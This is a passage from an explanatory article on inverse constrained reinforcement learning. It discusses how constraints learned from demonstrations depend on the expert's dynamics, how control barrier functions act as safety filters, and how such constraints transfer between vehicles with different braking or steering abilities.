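To test the argument, they simulated two cars that had to drive past a round obstacle of radius 1. Each car moves forward at a default speed of 0.6, and a disturbance can push it by up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and the less agile car by up to 0.7, and the same numbers limit how fast each can turn. The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, which is faster than the strongest diagonal push of about 0.85. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance can push it into an obstacle straight ahead.

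The experts knew where the obstacle was and drove between about 200 start and goal pairs. The researchers ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm on each car's demonstrations. For comparison, they computed the true tubes with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that treats driving as a game between the driver and the disturbance.

The less agile car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from its demonstrations resembled that tube. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle itself. The evidence for the match is mostly visual, because the numerical scores are labelled as comparing the learned constraints with the obstacle, not the tubes. Qadri and colleagues attribute the classification errors to places the experts seldom visited. The researchers used only about 200 tasks because the algorithm has to train a new policy for each one.

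The agile car may also explain why earlier researchers missed the difference between the tube and the failure set. According to the paper, ICRL researchers commonly use agile systems, for which the two are nearly the same.

### A constraint that makes planning easier

Learning the tube can help an agent that has the same dynamics as the expert. With a constraint that covers only the wall, the agent has to plan several seconds ahead to find that it cannot avoid a crash at 20 m/s from 30 metres away. With the tube, it only has to keep its next state outside. Qadri and colleagues compare this to learning a value function instead of a reward, because a value already includes later consequences. They expect the search for a safe policy to need fewer samples, but they did not measure this in their experiments.

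Learning from demonstrations could also replace a difficult calculation. Hamilton–Jacobi methods require a known failure set, and the computation involved grows rapidly with the number of state variables. The simulated car has three variables, so a grid with 200 points for each has 8 million points. At the same resolution, a grid for a quadcopter with 12 variables would have about $4\times10^{27}$ points.

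A control barrier function turns knowledge of the tube into a controller. It is a function $B(x)$ of the state that is zero or positive in a safe region. Everywhere in that region, the agent must have a control available that satisfies

$$\frac{dB}{dt} + \alpha B \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions in place of $\alpha B$.) The condition lets $B$ fall quickly while it is large but stops it from falling below zero, so an agent that starts in the safe region stays there.

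For the car with weaker brakes, a suitable function is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, $B = d - v^2/10$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the condition has these effects at 20 m/s:

| Distance to the wall | $B$ | What the driver may do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | Speed up by at most 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 | Hold the speed or brake |
| 60 m | 20 | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
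| 40 m | 0 | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

A safety filter applies this condition to a reference controller, which is designed for the task without accounting for safety. If the reference controller would hold the car at 20 m/s when it is 60 metres from the wall, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, which is to brake at 2.5 m/s². A safe region that excluded only the wall would not work, because it would include a car one metre away at 20 m/s, which would hit the wall under any control.

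In October 2025, Yang and Sibai combined the two ideas in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They train a neural network to serve as $B$, using labels from a learned constraint. Their algorithm, ICL-CBF, repeats four steps:

1. Run the reference controller from random starting points. Label each state it visits as unsafe if the constraint's score is at or above a threshold $\delta$, and as safe otherwise.
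2. Train $B$ to be positive on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition along safe steps.
3. Run the reference controller again, with $B$ as its filter.
4. Raise the constraint's score on the states that the filtered controller visits, and lower it on the expert's.

The reference controller replaces the nominal reward, and the method assumes that the expert departs from it only for safety. If the expert departs from it for another reason, such as avoiding a toll, the algorithm will forbid too much. The designer must also know the system's dynamics.

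The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, then the share that reached the goal. "True labels" is the same kind of network trained with correct labels. ROCBF is an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

| Task | ICL-CBF | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0%; 80.6% | 0%; 86.2% | 0%; 9.8% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2%; 99.8% | 0.6%; 99.4% | 5.0%; 95.0% |
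| Car at fixed speed | 1.8%; 97.6% | 0.3%; 99.6% | 69.3%; 6.4% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1%; 77.2% | 1.5%; 98.0% | 75.0%; 0% |

ICL-CBF came close to the version with true labels on the pendulum and the car, but collided far more often on the quadrotor. Part of that gap arose because Yang and Sibai skipped training $B$ in every round but the last and searched a grid of possible controls instead. When they trained $B$ in every round, training took about 25% longer and quadrotor collisions fell to 9.3%. The remaining collisions show that a neural network trained on samples does not have the guarantee of a true barrier function.

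Each expert in the tests was the same reference controller with a barrier function as its filter. This favoured the method, because its assumption about why experts depart from the controller held by design. Yang and Sibai found that performance was highly sensitive to $\delta$, which they set between 0.3 and 0.6. They suggest trying several values on validation data, but if that means counting collisions, the designer must already know what counts as a collision.

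### Giving the constraint to a different car

The tube becomes a disadvantage when an agent with different dynamics uses the learned constraint. Suppose the car that brakes at 8 m/s² uses a constraint learned from the car that brakes at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, it must start braking 40 metres from the wall, although it could stop in 25. It stays safe but gives up reward. If it starts a task at 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, it violates the constraint immediately, so no policy can satisfy the constraint even though the car could stop in time.

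In the other direction, the constraint permits 20 m/s at 30 metres, where the car with weaker brakes can no longer stop in time. The outcome depends on how the agent uses the constraint. If it plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes, it correctly finds that it has to start braking at 40 metres to avoid the forbidden states later on. A simple filter that checks only the next state would let the car continue to 25 metres, and it would then hit the wall at about 12 m/s even with its brakes fully on.

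Qadri and colleagues consider only agents that plan perfectly. They conclude that a constraint learned from a fully agile system transfers well to a less agile one, because the fully agile system's tube is just the failure set. They also claim that a constraint from a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious, but this conflicts with their assumption that the less agile system's tube is larger and contains the other. A less agile car that enters the smaller tube is already certain to hit the wall, so any plan that avoids the wall also avoids that tube. The car brakes at 40 metres whether it has to avoid the tube or only the wall.

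Transferring a constraint can make an agent too cautious when neither agent's tube contains the other's. A car with good steering might swerve round a post that is too close for a car with good brakes to stop, but at low speeds the car with good brakes might need less room. Each car's constraint would then forbid some states in which the other car is safe.

### Is a constraint independent of the dynamics?

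Liu and colleagues appear to take the opposite view in their survey. They write that the constraint in their shortest-path example, on which the fork is modeled, is independent of both the reward and the transition dynamics, since a forbidden state stays forbidden in any new environment.

They limit the claim to that example, and they are right about it. The traveller can choose not to step onto the bridge, so the tube contains only the bridge. The same is true in a gridworld where the agent moves one cell at a time, can stay where it is and never slips.

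Now suppose an icy slope leads down to the bridge. A traveller in ordinary shoes can't stop on the slope, so avoids it altogether, while one in spiked boots can walk halfway down and return. A constraint learned from the first traveller forbids the slope, and would still forbid it for the second. In that sense the constraint is independent of the dynamics, but the slope is dangerous only for someone in ordinary shoes. The survey's claim is about what a fixed constraint forbids, whereas Qadri and colleagues explain how the forbidden set depends on the expert who supplied the data.

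Learned rewards have the same problem, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result on new dynamics implies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that, under many models of expert behaviour, even an arbitrarily small change in the transition rule is enough to remove the guarantee that a learned reward will transfer. Limiting the rewards that the observer considers can restore some robustness to such changes.

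Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest defining constraints on features that don't depend on the dynamics. Suppose the constraint can depend on a car's distance to the wall but not on its speed, and the recordings include drivers parking a few centimetres away. The algorithm can then forbid little except touching the wall, whichever car the drivers used. But the designer has to know in advance that speed doesn't affect what counts as a failure.

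### Comparing experts with different dynamics

If nobody knows which features to use, demonstrations from different systems could help separate states that are dangerous in themselves from states where a system's dynamics make danger unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint for each system and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. The algorithm would do this by taking the lowest learned score at each state. They leave testing this idea to future work.

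At 20 m/s, one braking car's constraint forbids everything within 40 metres and the other's forbids everything within 25. Their intersection forbids only the last 25 metres, so it is the same as the constraint of the car with better brakes. Adding a car that brakes at 20 m/s² would reduce the distance to 10 metres, but no finite deceleration would reduce it to zero.

The method gains more from vehicles with different strengths. Suppose the obstacle is a post, and one vehicle can only swerve, which takes one second, while another can only brake, at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the swerving vehicle needs 20 metres to avoid the post and the braking vehicle needs 25. At 5 m/s, they need 5 metres and about 1.6 metres. The intersection of their constraints covers only the last 20 metres at the higher speed and the last 1.6 at the lower one, so it fits the post more closely than either constraint alone.

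Taking an intersection also removes false bans, since a harmless state stays forbidden only if every constraint forbids it. But a dangerous state is permitted if even one constraint misses it. If each of five constraints has an independent 5% chance of missing a dangerous state, the intersection misses it 23% of the time. The agent must then compute its own tube from the intersection, which no longer includes its braking distance.

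### Training against an opponent

Xu and Liu's *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) addresses the case where an observer has demonstrations from only one system but expects the dynamics to differ between training and use. It shows that this difference can make the inferred constraint much less reliable and lead to unsafe movements. Even when the constraint is known, a policy that satisfies it in training may easily violate it in the real environment if the two environments differ, as Sun, He and colleagues point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024).

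Xu and Liu's method, AR-ICRL, adds an opponent whose policy represents errors in the model of the dynamics. The learner trains a policy that copes with this interference, and the algorithm adjusts the constraint so that the learner behaves more like the expert. In the braking example, the opponent might weaken the brakes at the worst moment, so the learner would have to leave more room.

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, AR-ICRL outperformed other methods on a simulated half cheetah, ant and walker, under noise that was fully random, partly random or chosen by an adversary. Xu and Liu also co-wrote the survey, so this is not an independent assessment.

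An opponent prepares the agent only for the changes it can imitate, so the designer has to decide how strong to make it. If the opponent can reduce the braking rate from 8 to 6 m/s², an agent travelling at 20 m/s learns to leave about 33 metres, which is too little for a car that brakes at 5. If the opponent can reduce the rate to 2, the agent leaves 100 metres and gives up reward that either car could have collected safely.
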